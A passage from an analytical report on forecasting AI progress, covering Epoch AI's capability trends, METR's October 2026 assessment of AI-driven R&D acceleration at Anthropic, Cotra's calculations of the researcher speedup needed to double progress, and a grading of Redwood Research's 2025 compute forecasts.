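Effective compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer, although longer reasoning raises benchmark scores. Epoch AI reports that non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year. Comparing them with reasoning models doesn't isolate the effect of any one input, because reasoning models combine a new training method with more post-training and longer answers.

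Epoch AI also tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures of capability, by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Progress sped up on three of them: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models appeared to drive the change, but a curve through scores and dates can't separate the effect of their better algorithms from that of their greater use of compute.

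### How much AI contributes to the pace

All these projections assume that people and AI systems keep improving algorithms at the recent rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives evidence that the rate has already changed at one company. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

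They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably causes most of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its view of the causes. METR also warns that AECI favors tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later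 pace look more exceptional.

METR's result seems to conflict with Epoch's steady 14 points a year because the two measure different things. Epoch follows the best available model from any company, while METR also saw unreleased Anthropic models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

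A one-time jump could explain part of the rise. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview did so well because it was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, in which case progress might later slow again. METR's finding on training compute counts against this as the main explanation. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that the data also fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, which would still mean that progress has accelerated.

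In an August report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in the unredacted version implied a speedup factor of 1.97. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and a full doubling.

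On November 10, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its policy's threshold for doubled progress. The threshold requires two years of baseline progress in one year, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not current models, according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's newsletter, which lists a bot as co-author. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic therefore expects a doubling but has not reported a sustained one in its observed data.

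### What a doubling requires of researchers

Faster research improves algorithms but doesn't directly increase training compute, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the consequences. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If c and a are the continuous growth rates of training compute and efficiency, and a′ is the new rate for efficiency, doubling the overall pace requires

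c + a′ = 2(c + a)

a′ / a = 2 + c / a

With training compute growing fivefold a year, this ratio is 2.7 if algorithmic progress was tenfold a year and 3.5 if it was threefold. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. To account for a 2.7- to 3.5-fold acceleration, AI would have to do the equivalent of speeding up researchers by a factor of about 7 to 12, the squares of those numbers. Cotra gets 4 to 9 after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. New ideas become harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

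Anthropic earlier claimed that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculates the required gain as about 40-fold and argues that this would do much more than double progress. In Cotra's simple model, a 40-fold gain would make algorithms improve √40 = 6.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 3.2 to 4.1 times as fast before diminishing returns.

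There are weaker signs of AI's help at other companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. That measures programming output, which may not lead to better models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research-related abilities are improving fast, but warn that this improvement is getting harder to measure.

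Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends largely on the returns to research. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, defines these returns as r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is greater than 1, automated research could keep speeding up in a feedback loop. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. They would be several times higher if algorithmic progress were 10 times a year instead of 3, but lower if some past gains were credited to larger training runs. Ho leans toward the view that compute is a strong bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though it is not confident in this assessment.

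A forecast should therefore include more than one scenario. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI in September 2026. If both inputs stayed on trend, the best score a year later would be about 180. If training compute growth slowed to 2.5 times a year and affected new models immediately, the best score would be 176 to 178. If the whole frontier accelerated as much as Anthropic's AECI scores did, the best score would rise by 14 × 1.9 = 27 points to 193, with a range of 187 to 205 based on METR's interval. This last scenario is the least certain because it applies one company's acceleration to the whole industry.

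### Grading earlier forecasts

Redwood's May 2025 post is useful to grade because it gave separate numbers for each input:

| Quantity | Redwood Research, May 2025 | Latest estimate | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Slowing from 4.5× to about 3.5× a year | 5× since 2020 | Can't be graded yet |
| Spending on training | 2.6× a year | 3.5× | Too low |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.35× a year | 1.49× | Slightly low |
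| Algorithmic progress | 4.5× a year | 10×, interval 2–50× | Within the interval |
| Compute slowdown | Around 2029 | Trend meets supply around 2027 or 2028 | Too early to grade |

The current figure of 5 times a year is an average since 2020, so it doesn't refute the forecast of 3.5 times. From Grok-3 in February 2025 to November 2026, growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised the largest training run to 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and growth of 5 times a year to 7.7 × 10^27. These differ by a factor of 1.9, which is less than the error in many of Epoch's compute estimates, so one new estimate probably wouldn't show which growth rate is right.

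Some of Redwood's reasons can be checked separately. It expected developers to put more compute into reinforcement learning, which fits what they have done since. It also expected them to stop lengthening their training runs, but there is too little recent data on run length to judge that prediction. Finally, it expected a lack of investment or chip factories to slow compute growth, but memory became the tighter limit on chip production during 2025.

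*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forum post, predicted that growth in the length of tasks models can complete would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. METR's assessment and the steady ECI trend show no sign of a slowdown through October 2026, but neither measures time horizons directly, and the forecast period extends through 2027.

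Forecasts of AI's own contribution have mostly been too low. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. METR's estimate of 2 times is well above that range, although its lower figure of 1.3 is at the top of it. Todd may have been right about the spring, since METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI only for October.

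### How much depends on one source

Nearly every number in the projection comes from Epoch:

| Input | Role of Epoch | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and cost | Estimates both | A few developers' disclosures |
| Chip sales and performance per dollar | Estimates both | Nvidia's revenue, reported chip prices |
| Developers' computing capacity | Estimates it | OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts, Anthropic's accounts |
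| Algorithmic progress | Its researchers led several of the studies | Price-based estimates |
| Capability | Runs the ECI | METR's time horizons, the Artificial Analysis index |

Redwood started from Epoch's figures for training compute and algorithmic progress, and Scher used Epoch's compute data, so neither is an independent check on Epoch. METR had Anthropic's internal scores, which are independent of Epoch's tests, but the index that combines them is adapted from Epoch's.

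The consistency check at the start can also miss errors. Where Epoch estimates a run's cost from its chip-hours, an error in the chip-hours affects compute and cost equally, so comparing their growth rates won't reveal it.

Some shared errors cancel out. If training compute really grew 4 times a year instead of 5, a study that calculates algorithmic progress as a residual would find algorithmic progress of 3.75 times a year instead of 3, and the product would still be 15. The errors cancel only if both rates come from the same data and years, so a forecaster who combines compute growth from a 2026 trend with algorithmic progress from a 2024 study can't rely on this.
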